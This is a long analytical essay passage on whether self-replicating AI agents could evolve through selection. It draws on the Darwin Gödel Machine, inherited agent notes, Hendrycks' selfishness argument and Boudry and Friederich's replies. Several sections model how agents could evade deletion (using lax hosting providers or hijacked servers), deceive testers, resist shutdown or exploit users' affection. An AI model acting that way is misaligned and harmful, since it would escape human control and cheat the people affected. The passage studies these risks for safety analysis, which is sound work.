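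The main reply to Boudry is that malware could not redesign itself. When defenders repaired a flaw or learned to recognise a behaviour, they could stop every copy that depended on it, and the malware could not get around the defence until a person wrote a new version. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that if copies behaved differently, some would survive such a defence and multiply. They also concede that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, and that defenders might find a feature that all the variants shared.

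Boudry could reasonably reply that malware did not have to rely on random mutation, because its human authors understood the defences and could often make money by beating them. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that antivirus systems dealt successfully with the hundreds of thousands of new programs these authors produced in 2007. An evolving population of AI agents would be a greater threat only if it could produce working changes faster or more cheaply than human authors did, or tailor them to each machine.

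## What changes when language models supply the variation?

Whenever defenders found a way to stop a piece of malware, a programmer had to write the next version. A language model can now do much of that work, because it can read a program, suggest a change and write the new code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system of this kind, Evolution through Large Models, which used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". If an AI agent changed its own files this way whenever it copied itself, its copies could pass on differences that no person had written.

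### Changes with an aim

Unlike random errors, the changes a language model makes to a program usually leave it able to run, because the model was trained on a lot of working code. Many of these changes may still be useless.

A model can also change an agent's code to fix a particular failure. Suppose an agent can't install itself on a server because the server has an old version of Python. A random change to the agent's code is no more likely to fix this than to do anything else. A model can use the error message to rewrite the installation routine for the older version, then test it before the agent makes another copy of itself.

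A language model can also write a fifty-line routine in one step, so evolution could reach an ability that is useless until it is complete. Avida's programs evolved their hardest calculation only when they also earned rewards for simpler ones. That result is one of the better reasons to doubt that software on the internet could evolve complicated skills, but language models weaken it, at least for skills they can already program.

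A language model uses computing power each time it proposes a change, while random copying errors require none. An agent outside human control would have to find this computing power or pay for it.

Agents can also take code from unrelated systems. Müller and colleagues compare this with gene transfer between bacteria, which can acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance from another species. Some macro viruses picked up unrelated code by accident, but an agent could do it deliberately, by searching public code for a routine it needs and adapting it. A useful routine could then spread through a population much faster than by descent alone. But if every agent adopts the same routine, selection has one fewer difference to act on.

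Researchers first tried much of this on prompts. *Promptbreeder* (2023) describes a system with a population whose members each typically had two prompts for solving a task and a third that told the model how to alter them. The system altered the third prompt too, so its way of producing variation could improve along with the task prompts. In Tierra, by contrast, Ray set the error rates and the programs could not influence what kind of errors occurred. Without any change to the model's weights, Promptbreeder did better than leading prompting methods on standard tests of arithmetic and common-sense reasoning.

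### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later applied the same idea to whole agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, they built a population of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the researchers tested each new agent instead.

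Each agent was a set of Python files around a language model with fixed weights. The first one had only two tools, for running commands and for editing files. One cycle went as follows:

1. **Parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores have a better chance, as do agents with few working offspring, and every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Proposed change.** The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
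3. **Test.** The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and in one of the two experiments the best agents went on to a further 140.
4. **Archive.** The system keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent. It discards the others.
5. **Next parent.** The system picks again from the larger archive. It may choose the new agent, the same parent or a distant relative.

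The researchers ran 80 of these cycles for each experiment. The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, but its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. Some descendants made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

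Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Some lineages in Avida had also passed through less fit programs. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder, and the results were worse.

In another comparison, which matters more for evolution, the researchers had the original agent write all the changes instead of letting each parent write its own. Scores improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. So offspring in the full system appear to have inherited a better ability to produce offspring, as well as better coding skills. Zhang and colleagues had counted on this, because changing an agent's code is a coding task.

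The researchers still chose the tests and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping offspring, and the agents could not change those rules. This was artificial selection for skill at programming tasks. The researchers also confined the agents to isolated test environments with time limits. The one filter that would apply anywhere is that an agent must still be able to edit code, because otherwise it can't make modified offspring.

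People also paid for the experiments. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, producing roughly one new agent every four hours, and incurred what the researchers call "significant API costs", meaning fees for using companies' models. Their funders included the Vector Institute, Canadian public research programmes and Schmidt Futures. A wild population would have to earn money and find servers, which no agent in the experiments had to do, and it would also have to pay for its failed variants.

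AlphaEvolve, another system from 2025, uses a similar cycle but evolves solutions to a problem, while the system that produces them stays the same. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among its uses. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a cycle that "mimics natural selection", in which a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. But the user typically supplies the evaluator, which again makes the selection artificial. Writing a good evaluator can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

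Newer systems leave more of the process to the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring whole branches of the family tree. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Wen (2026) surveys this work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. He finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

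### Notes that pass from one agent to the next

An agent need not change its code to give its copies an advantage. It can also pass on its notes, which is Lamarckian inheritance.

If an agent discovers how to get past an obstacle and writes down the solution, all its later copies can start with it. If agents share a memory, all of them can use the solution the next time they check it. This can be much faster than selection, which needs dozens of generations to make a rare variant common even if it has a 10% advantage.

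Continual Harness, the system that Rana and Singh discuss, lets an agent revise its instructions and notes while it works. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes four kinds of entry in the system. Prompt notes hold instructions about behaviour, memories hold facts, skills hold procedures that the agent can run, and the fourth kind describes roles for helper agents. The agent can request an edit, or a second call to the model can review what happened and suggest one. The software records the reason for each edit and keeps old versions so it can undo a bad change. The original base prompt and the model's weights stay fixed.

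Most importantly for heredity, entries are either local to one session or global and available in later sessions. An agent can leave global entries to its successors, but the agents form a lineage in the evolutionary sense only if different agents leave different entries and some agents produce more successors as a result.

Companies have a reason to want agents that learn this way, because it avoids retraining the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes customer-service agents that search a shared memory before a task. They are instructed to save new lessons for future agents, correct incomplete ones and report which lessons were relevant. Every agent can draw on the same lessons, so no agent inherits an advantage over another, although the lessons may compete for the agents' attention.

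The AI company Anthropic tested how inherited notes affect agents that might copy themselves. Its post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026) was mainly about whether small models could spread between cheap devices. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when instances of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, read notes left by earlier instances, their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

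The failure rate fell from 55% to 16% in five generations, which is a large improvement. This could have happened in two ways. If each generation only added to the previous one's notes, the notes improved without selection. If several lines of notes competed, and the researchers or the test kept only the successful ones, selection contributed too. The Digital Trends article doesn't report which of these happened, how many trials there were, or what the exact task was. I think the safest reading is that useful experience can build up across generations of a small model. The figures alone aren't evidence that a population evolved.

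The agents also did not support themselves in the wild. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Agents that consist of a few text files

A "personality self-replicator", a term from March 2026, is an agent that reproduces by copying only its notes and instructions. The usual example is based on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents that became very popular early that year. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest.

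Such an agent could copy itself by renting a server, installing OpenClaw, uploading its files and starting the program. The upload is the easy part because the files total only 50 kilobytes, which would take 0.04 seconds to send over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills a terabyte and would take more than nine days to send over the same connection.

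The files are also easy to alter. An agent can add a sentence to its instructions or combine its notes with another agent's, and the result will nearly always work because the model reads it as ordinary text. Personality files can therefore vary a great deal without disabling the agent, and its copies inherit the changes exactly.

The drawback is that the agent depends on somebody else's model, so it needs a working account and, in most cases, money. The company that runs the model can close the account or train the model to refuse the agent's requests, although the agent might switch to another provider. If the company replaces the model, every agent that uses it may behave differently, even though none of them has inherited a change.

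Dependence on a shared model also limits what selection can favour. Files could spread because they contain instructions to make more copies, or notes on which hosting services do little to check their customers, but selection can't favour a cleverer model because the agents don't copy the model.

A small model would make an agent more independent but less capable. Saxton installed a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters on the cheap computer that controlled the lights in his house. The model's file was only 768 megabytes, which the same slow connection could send in about ten minutes. He gave the model a list of three devices it could control, and it tried to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model that makes such mistakes would probably struggle to rent a server and install itself there, even if it were easy to copy.

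### Where the gains run out

Agents can pass on mistakes as well as discoveries through their notes. Suppose an agent fails to log in to a hosting service during a temporary fault and writes that the service never accepts new accounts. Its copies read the note, avoid the service and never find out that the note is wrong. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) identifies this problem in agents that carry forward their reflections, where a reflection that generalises too far can persist and mislead later instances. Its proposed system revises old lessons according to how well they work in later tasks.

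Selection could also remove a bad note, but only if some agents lack it and leave more copies of themselves. If a population shares all its notes, every agent would have the bad one. Keeping lineages separate would protect against this, but good discoveries would then spread more slowly.

A shared language model can also make a population more uniform. Random errors differ from copy to copy, but a thousand agents that use the same model may all propose much the same solution to the same obstacle. A defence that stops that solution would then stop all of them. A shared model may also help explain why the warriors in Kumar and colleagues' separate Core War runs came to perform alike, though the similar tests they faced may explain it too.

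I doubt the agents would become identical. Models give somewhat different answers to the same prompt, and agents with different notes would give them different starting points. Zhang and colleagues found that different ways of implementing the same feature could lead to very different scores, so selection could still favour some agents over others even if they all had the same idea. They also had to preserve variety deliberately, through the archive and the preference for parents with few offspring. Nobody would do that for a population on the open internet, although differences between machines and defences might also help preserve variety.

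The model's fixed weights also limit how much evolved code can help. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench and ran it with models it had not used during evolution. Its code raised the score by 10 percentage points with OpenAI's o3-mini, from 23% to 33%, and by 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. Better notes and tools can help a model use the abilities it has, but a description of a long series of steps is of limited help to a model that can't carry them out reliably.

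Agents could escape this limit if they learned to change weights as well. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes experiments that Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators published in November 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edited the weights of smaller models. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that in one experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not take part, thought that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people. The edited models were also much weaker than Astra and thousands of times smaller.

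Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) that an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights, using practice problems with graded answers and a programming workspace without training tools. According to The Rio Times, the best edit raised the model's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions that used this version of the test. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication.

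A self-copying agent that could make such edits would no longer have to rely on a fixed model, but it would have to move the whole model file each time it reproduced. It would then lose the main advantage of a personality self-replicator. Fan and colleagues' experiment produced improved versions of a model, but the model began every session with its original weights, so none of its edits built on an earlier one.

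## Why might selection favour AI that serves itself?

The worry that machines could evolve at people's expense is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler argued in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were developing much as species do, only faster. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought people might be better off that way, but he ended by calling for war on the machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to take over designing and building themselves, and then to evolve without human help.

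Neither of them explained in any detail why evolved machines should harm people. Hendrycks's 2023 paper tries to.

### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, even when engineers train them from scratch, because the engineers reuse designs and data that worked. People will also copy or imitate some systems more than others. He compares this to how users abandoned Internet Explorer and Microsoft built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome, its rival.

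In the browser example, selection worked in people's favour, because users left Internet Explorer when it became slow, unstable and insecure. To conclude that selection favours AI that serves itself, Hendrycks has to show that something will go wrong with how AIs are chosen.

He expects competition between companies and between militaries to take much of the choice away from people. In a story he calls hypothetical, companies at first check their agents' work carefully. After months of finding nothing to correct, they drop the checks to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals and give agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that holds back loses business to its rivals. Eventually AI systems develop new AI systems, and people have little influence over what the next generation is like.

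Hendrycks argues that under this pressure, the agents that spread will tend to be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then mate again sooner. The lions don't need to understand this for the behaviour to spread.

His main reason for expecting the same of AI is that constraints remove options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents usually do the same things, but only the second can break the law when doing so is profitable and hard to detect. Deceiving people, gathering power and avoiding shutdown could help an agent spread in the same way. A careful developer couldn't prevent this alone, because its agents would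 lose out to less scrupulous ones.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a cash machine that replaces a bank clerk is selfish too, so evidence that AI is replacing workers gives us little reason to expect it to resist deletion. Second, extra options help an AI only if using them gives it an advantage. A bank might well prefer an agent that never breaks the law, since the bank would have to pay the fines.

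### What the mathematics leaves open

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the mathematical basis for applying Darwin's ideas outside biology. It also shows where his argument could fail. The equation gives the change in the average value of a trait over one generation:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies the individual leaves, W is the population's average w, and d is the average difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. E means the average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

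Suppose half the agents in a population will cut corners (z = 1) and the other half never will (z = 0). If the corner-cutters leave 1.2 copies each and the others leave 1.0, the average number of copies is 1.1 and the covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.05. When copies are exact, d is zero, so the corner-cutters' share rises by 0.05 / 1.1, from 50% to about 54.5%.

If customers drop the agents they catch cutting corners, so that corner-cutters leave only 0.9 copies each, their share falls to about 47.4%. The second term can also reverse the result. If corner-cutters leave 1.2 copies each, but a developer retrains the copies and 10% of them stop cutting corners, the share falls to about 49.1%.

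The population meets Lewontin's conditions in all these cases. Those conditions imply that selection will happen, but they don't determine which traits it will favour. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore holds only if markets and armies reward selfish behaviour more than customers, regulators and retraining penalise it. Evolutionary theory can't settle whether they do, because that depends on the economy and military competition.

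The argument from selection doesn't depend on AI wanting to survive or reasoning about survival. That separates it from instrumental convergence, the better-known argument that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, finds instrumental convergence weak and speculative, but he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures.

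Selection could act on selfish behaviour that AI agents have already learned from human writing. *Instrumental succession* compares a language model's early training on human text to Lamarckian inheritance, because what people have learned becomes a kind of innate knowledge in the model. Human writing contains many examples of lying, bargaining and fighting to stay alive. An agent could imitate these even if none of its ancestors had gained from them, and selection would then only have to make the behaviour more common. A single model's attempt to avoid shutdown therefore isn't evidence that anything has evolved.

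### Why altruism might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced much helpful behaviour. Biologists explain most of it through kinship, reciprocity or competition between groups, and Hendrycks argues that none of these would reliably make AI altruistic towards people.

A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. Under Hamilton's rule, it spreads when r × b > c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is the relative's gain and c is the helper's loss. For full siblings, r is one half, so selection favours helping if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For two exact copies of an agent, r is 1, so selection could favour a copy that sacrifices itself to save two others. Between an agent and a person, r is practically zero. Kinship could therefore make a thousand copies cooperate closely with each other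 while giving them no reason to help anyone else.

Reciprocity can work between strangers and even between species. In a simple model of repeated encounters, helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is greater than c / b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the returned favour is worth. If c is 1 and b is 3, the chance must be greater than one in three. Reputation extends this to strangers who have heard how an agent treated others. But reciprocity only protects people who have something to offer. Hendrycks points out that selfish humans depend on other humans to get what they want, while AI might eventually not need humans at all.

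For now, people run the power stations, make the chips and own the servers, so an agent that openly cheats them risks losing everything it runs on. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for a future in which AI has taken over most of that work, or for agents that can cheat undetected.

Competition between groups could favour cooperation within the successful groups. A team of people and AI agents might beat a team of agents alone if the people contribute something useful. Hendrycks expects mixed teams to have this advantage at first, but to lose it once AI is better at nearly everything. He notes that a jury can be more accurate than a single expert, but a jury of adults and toddlers is not. If he is right, competition would eventually favour teams without people.

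This removes some reasons to expect kindness from AI that evolves without guidance. It doesn't mean such AI would be hostile, and it doesn't apply to AI whose breeders deliberately select for helpfulness, as dog breeders did.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat that difference as central in their 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In what they call a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever spreads or persists best becomes common.

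Since the 1960s, researchers have used genetic algorithms to breed solutions to problems. Promptbreeder and AutoML-Zero are recent examples of this kind of breeding. AutoML-Zero, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas in machine learning. Tierra, by contrast, was a small ecosystem in which Ray set up the rules but did not pick the winners.

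Müller and colleagues consider the ecosystem scenario more dangerous, but they also think breeding can go wrong. Farmers have mostly bred plants and animals for traits that don't help them escape from the farm, such as larger fruit or more milk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving the people who test it. Deception could spread without anyone selecting for it, because it comes with the ability developers want, just as a harmless comment spreads with a successful program.

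Testing may not catch the problem. Müller and colleagues call the evaluation of complex AI "phenotypic", meaning that people judge a system by its behaviour because they can't read its dispositions from its weights. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks, they should expect about 100 disasters. Hendrycks similarly argues that a product that only appears useful may sell as well as a useful one.

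It is uncertain how strongly ability and evasion are linked. A system could become better at mathematics without becoming more likely to deceive its testers, and developers can test for deception as well as ability. Breeding is risky only to the extent that the wanted and unwanted traits occur together and testers miss the unwanted ones.

In an ecosystem, nobody can reject the deceptive variants. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports this claim for parasitism and cheating, but its parasites exploited other programs and never affected Ray or the other software on his laptop. An AI agent that evolved to serve itself might likewise find it easiest to exploit other agents, for example by stealing their accounts.

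People could suffer anyway. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes much further in its press release, saying that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicator "will sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". But a population could waste a good deal of computing power and electricity while remaining far too small to threaten anyone's survival. To become that dangerous, it would have to keep growing for a long time while people failed to stop it.

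### Why human-level intelligence isn't the threshold

In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues suggest that an important milestone may be the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity. After that, a population of AIs could acquire abilities that its first members lacked. They think this milestone may matter more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Discussions of AI risk often focus on AGI, which they call "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity".

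Their examples include cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled Earth's atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. The microbes had no intentions, but they had a very long time and no opponents who understood what was happening. They are therefore better evidence that mindless growth can do great damage than that AI could do it soon.

Manipulation doesn't require great intelligence either. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues mention people's appetite for sugar and their response to THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. They also say that current language models can exploit the desire for affection. A user who becomes fond of an agent may keep it running for longer and may even pay for it. If the agent's copies inherit the behaviour that made the user fond of it, selection can favour that behaviour without any agent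 planning to manipulate anyone.

### What a "major transition" would be

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a new major transition in evolution, a term that Szathmáry introduced with the biologist John Maynard Smith in 1995. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that the pair mainly meant changes in how living things store and transmit information. Often, things that had once reproduced independently could also now reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. For example, the complex cells of plants and animals probably began when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, and both had descended from free-living organisms.

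Only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum. The number is uncertain partly because biologists disagree about what counts as one. The original list included the origin of human language, which changed how information passes between generations but did not fuse people into larger organisms. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions like this from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection.

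AI might already qualify in the informational sense, since models can store and pass on what people have learned. Müller and colleagues also see teams of agents starting to act as larger units, but they acknowledge that people still maintain the systems and that open-ended evolution has not begun. AI does not yet qualify in the stricter sense, because agents that don't yet reproduce independently can't give up that independence to a larger whole.

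Whether evolving AI agents would count as an evolutionary transition doesn't affect the immediate risk much. The Mirai botnet disrupted websites without being such a transition, and a population of evolving agents could be a serious nuisance long before biologists agreed on how to classify it.

### How deletion can select for evasion

Müller and colleagues' most specific warning is that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population will select most strongly for whatever lets individuals escape control. Antibiotics are the standard comparison. The National Academies say that penicillin easily cured most infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in the mid-1940s, but that antibiotics have since driven bacteria to evolve powerful defences against all but the newest drugs.

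The same arithmetic applies to software. Imagine 10,000 copies of an agent, ten of which carry a heritable trait that lets them evade deletion, such as an instruction to rent servers from companies that rarely check their customers. In each round, defenders delete 99% of the copies without the trait and none of those with it. The survivors then copy themselves until there are 10,000 again.

| Stage | Evaders | Others | Evaders' share |
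|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the first deletion | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| After the survivors refill the population | 910 | 9,090 | 9.1% |
| After the second deletion | 910 | 91 | 90.9% |
| After the survivors refill it again | 9,092 | 908 | 90.9% |

Each round of deletion multiplies the ratio of evaders to other copies by 100. The defenders' first attempt removes about 9,890 copies, which would look like a success. Their third removes only about 900, even though their method still catches the same share of the copies it can detect.

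The example's most important assumption is that the survivors can copy themselves without help. If they can't, the evaders' share still rises from 0.1% to 9% and then 91%, but only 110 copies remain after the first deletion and 11 after the second. Defenders could then take their time finding the last few. The evaders would also stay few if people did the copying, since a developer who noticed ten agents evading deletion would be unlikely to copy them to make the next 10,000.

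The trait must also exist before deletion begins or arise soon afterwards. If one copy in a million has it, a population of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing it. Early deletion therefore also helps by keeping the population small, which leaves fewer chances for an evader to appear. The table does not include this benefit. The protection is weaker if a language model can work out why other copies disappeared and write a change that helps it evade deletion.

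Evasion may also put agents at a disadvantage, since servers with lax owners could be slow or expensive. Suppose that evaders leave half as many surviving copies as other agents in every generation, except when defenders delete agents. If ten generations pass between deletions, the ratio of evaders to other agents falls by a factor of 1,024 before the deletion raises it by a factor of 100, so the trait becomes rarer. If only five generations pass, the ratio falls by a factor of 32 before the deletion, and the trait spreads.

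Finally, the defenders in the example never learn. Real defenders might notice that the survivors all use the same hosting companies, and might ask those companies for help. Selection would then favour copies that survived some other way, if there were any.

Attacking a population as hard as possible isn't always the best way to control it. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports a widespread belief in agriculture that pesticides stay effective for longer if farmers contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them, because the surviving ordinary pests compete with the resistant ones. For patients at risk of drug resistance, the analysis finds that containment could help in some situations, while in others the usual aggressive treatment takes longer to fail. Containment looks risky against AI agents that can rewrite themselves, since any copy left running could produce one that evades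 control.

A population of AI agents can die out even under imperfect human control, as long as every variant's reproduction number (the average number of successful copies a copy makes before somebody removes it) stays below one. Variants that evade control could then become the majority as the population shrinks, but it would still die out. According to the HUN-REN release, human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", which is stricter than this condition but, as a rule for developers, leaves a margin for error.

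### Agents that pay for their own copies

An agent that earned more than it cost to run could rent servers and pay for a model like any other customer, then spend what was left on copies of itself. It wouldn't necessarily have to hide or break into anything. Hendrycks imagines companies giving agents access to bank accounts. In the economic argument, agents would also use those accounts to reproduce.

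Suppose an agent earns $12 a day from small programming jobs and spends $10 on servers and inference, and that setting up a copy costs $40. It can pay for one copy every 20 days. If every copy immediately starts earning and copying itself at the same rate, one agent becomes 1,024 after 200 days. A variant that earns $14 a day with the same expenses can pay for a copy every ten days, and would become more than a million in the same time. Its income is only about 17% higher, but it can copy itself twice as often because its profit is twice as large.

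An agent that lasts longer can produce more copies of itself than one that earns more per day. An agent that makes a profit of $2 a day and runs for 100 days can pay for five copies. One that makes $4 a day but angers its customers and loses its account after 15 days can pay for only one. Selection could therefore favour agents that are reliable and pleasant, at least towards the people who could shut them down.

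Selection might favour self-serving agents because an agent that keeps its profits can pay for copies of itself, while an otherwise identical agent that sends everything to its owner cannot. If the owner decides whether to reinvest, people are still breeding agents for profit, and the owner can stop when the agents become a nuisance. The agents' spread stops depending on human choice only if they control the accounts themselves, perhaps because the owner has lost interest or deliberately set them up that way.

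Growth like this couldn't continue for long. A million agents offering the same programming service would push its price down, and agents whose income fell below $10 a day would start to run out of money. The survivors would be those that found cheaper computing power, moved into other work or cheated successfully. An agent with a hijacked server would have almost no running costs, so competition among agents that began by earning money honestly could end up favouring something like malware.

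The calculation also assumes that an agent can reliably earn more than it spends, which is the hardest part. An agent that could do this would compete with people by working for less and by bidding for the same servers and electricity. It might also meet less resistance than a worm does, because a hosting company loses money when malware takes over its machines but would have no commercial reason to delete an agent that pays its bills.

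## Is AI evolution more like breeding dogs than like wild nature?

Whether selection makes AI selfish depends on what gets an AI copied, which people have mostly decided so far. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and differ in success, but the same is true of cocker spaniels, so these conditions alone don't make AI likely to seek power.

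### Degrees of Darwinism

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed grading evolving populations along several dimensions, which together form what he called a Darwinian space. In paradigm cases, individuals vary a lot, copying is accurate, and success depends more on an individual's traits than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they may grow thanks to their strengths but do not clearly reproduce.

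Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is a long way from the paradigm on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | Largely engineers with some idea of what will work |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a whole new design |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From any system whose methods are known |
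| What settles which variants spread | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Not all of these differences make AI safer. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when companies freely adopt each other's improvements, because the lines of descent become tangled. But they also note that bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve.

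They give most weight to foresight, which can guide both the changes people make and the choice among the results. The choice matters more, since a dog breeder gets the kind of dog he wants even though the mutations are random. By the same reasoning, language models' ability to make purposeful changes to an agent's code isn't reassuring. If nobody controlled the copying, a well-aimed change would help an agent spread just as it now helps a company improve its product.

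### Who decides what gets copied

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks changes his definition of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that AI undergoes natural selection, but breeding also meets those conditions. He then relies on what evolution has done in the wild to argue that the result will be selfish. Wild animals that protect themselves and gather resources usually leave more offspring, but dogs that attack people often don't.

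They don't conclude that domesticated AI is safe. Some breeders have deliberately bred aggressive dogs. An army that selects AI systems for lethality has domesticated them in the technical sense, because it decides which ones to copy.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that, without breeders, AI systems that copied themselves and competed for processor time and money over many generations might come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this a potentially grave danger to human societies. As an illustration, they cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce. Somebody might set up such a contest on purpose, or release AI into the wild by mistake.

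Even then, they argue, selection might not be blind. Highly intelligent AI could plan its own evolution, and they ask why a superintelligence would submit to such a clumsy process. But it might have no choice, because even if every agent plans carefully, agents whose plans lead to more copies will become common, whether or not any agent intended it. Planning replaces selection only if one agent, or a group that keeps its agreements, controls all the copying.

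### Docility in a ruthless market

Hendrycks expects competition to take the choice away from breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always erode safety, citing aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources.

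Even harsh competition between companies can therefore favour docile products. But aviation and nuclear power operate under strict regulation and liability laws, so we can learn little from them about what competition does without such rules. It also matters who gets hurt. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent that cheats strangers may make its owner richer, at least until somebody catches it.

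Boudry and Friederich also discuss the objection that nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in many more ways. They reply that wide use also subjects AI to many kinds of testing, and they see no reason why these tests would reward selfishness.

Engineers also understand reactors far better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes unknowingly produced poisonous potatoes. Breeding without understanding is risky, but breeders still choose what to breed, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that developers' mistakes would together make AI selfish.

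One objection is that an AI that knew how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide it. They add that for deception to evolve gradually, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers ever responding effectively. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. It is weaker if a model has already learned some self-serving behaviour from human writing, since that behaviour could persist if selection didn't remove it.

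### Drives without an evolutionary past

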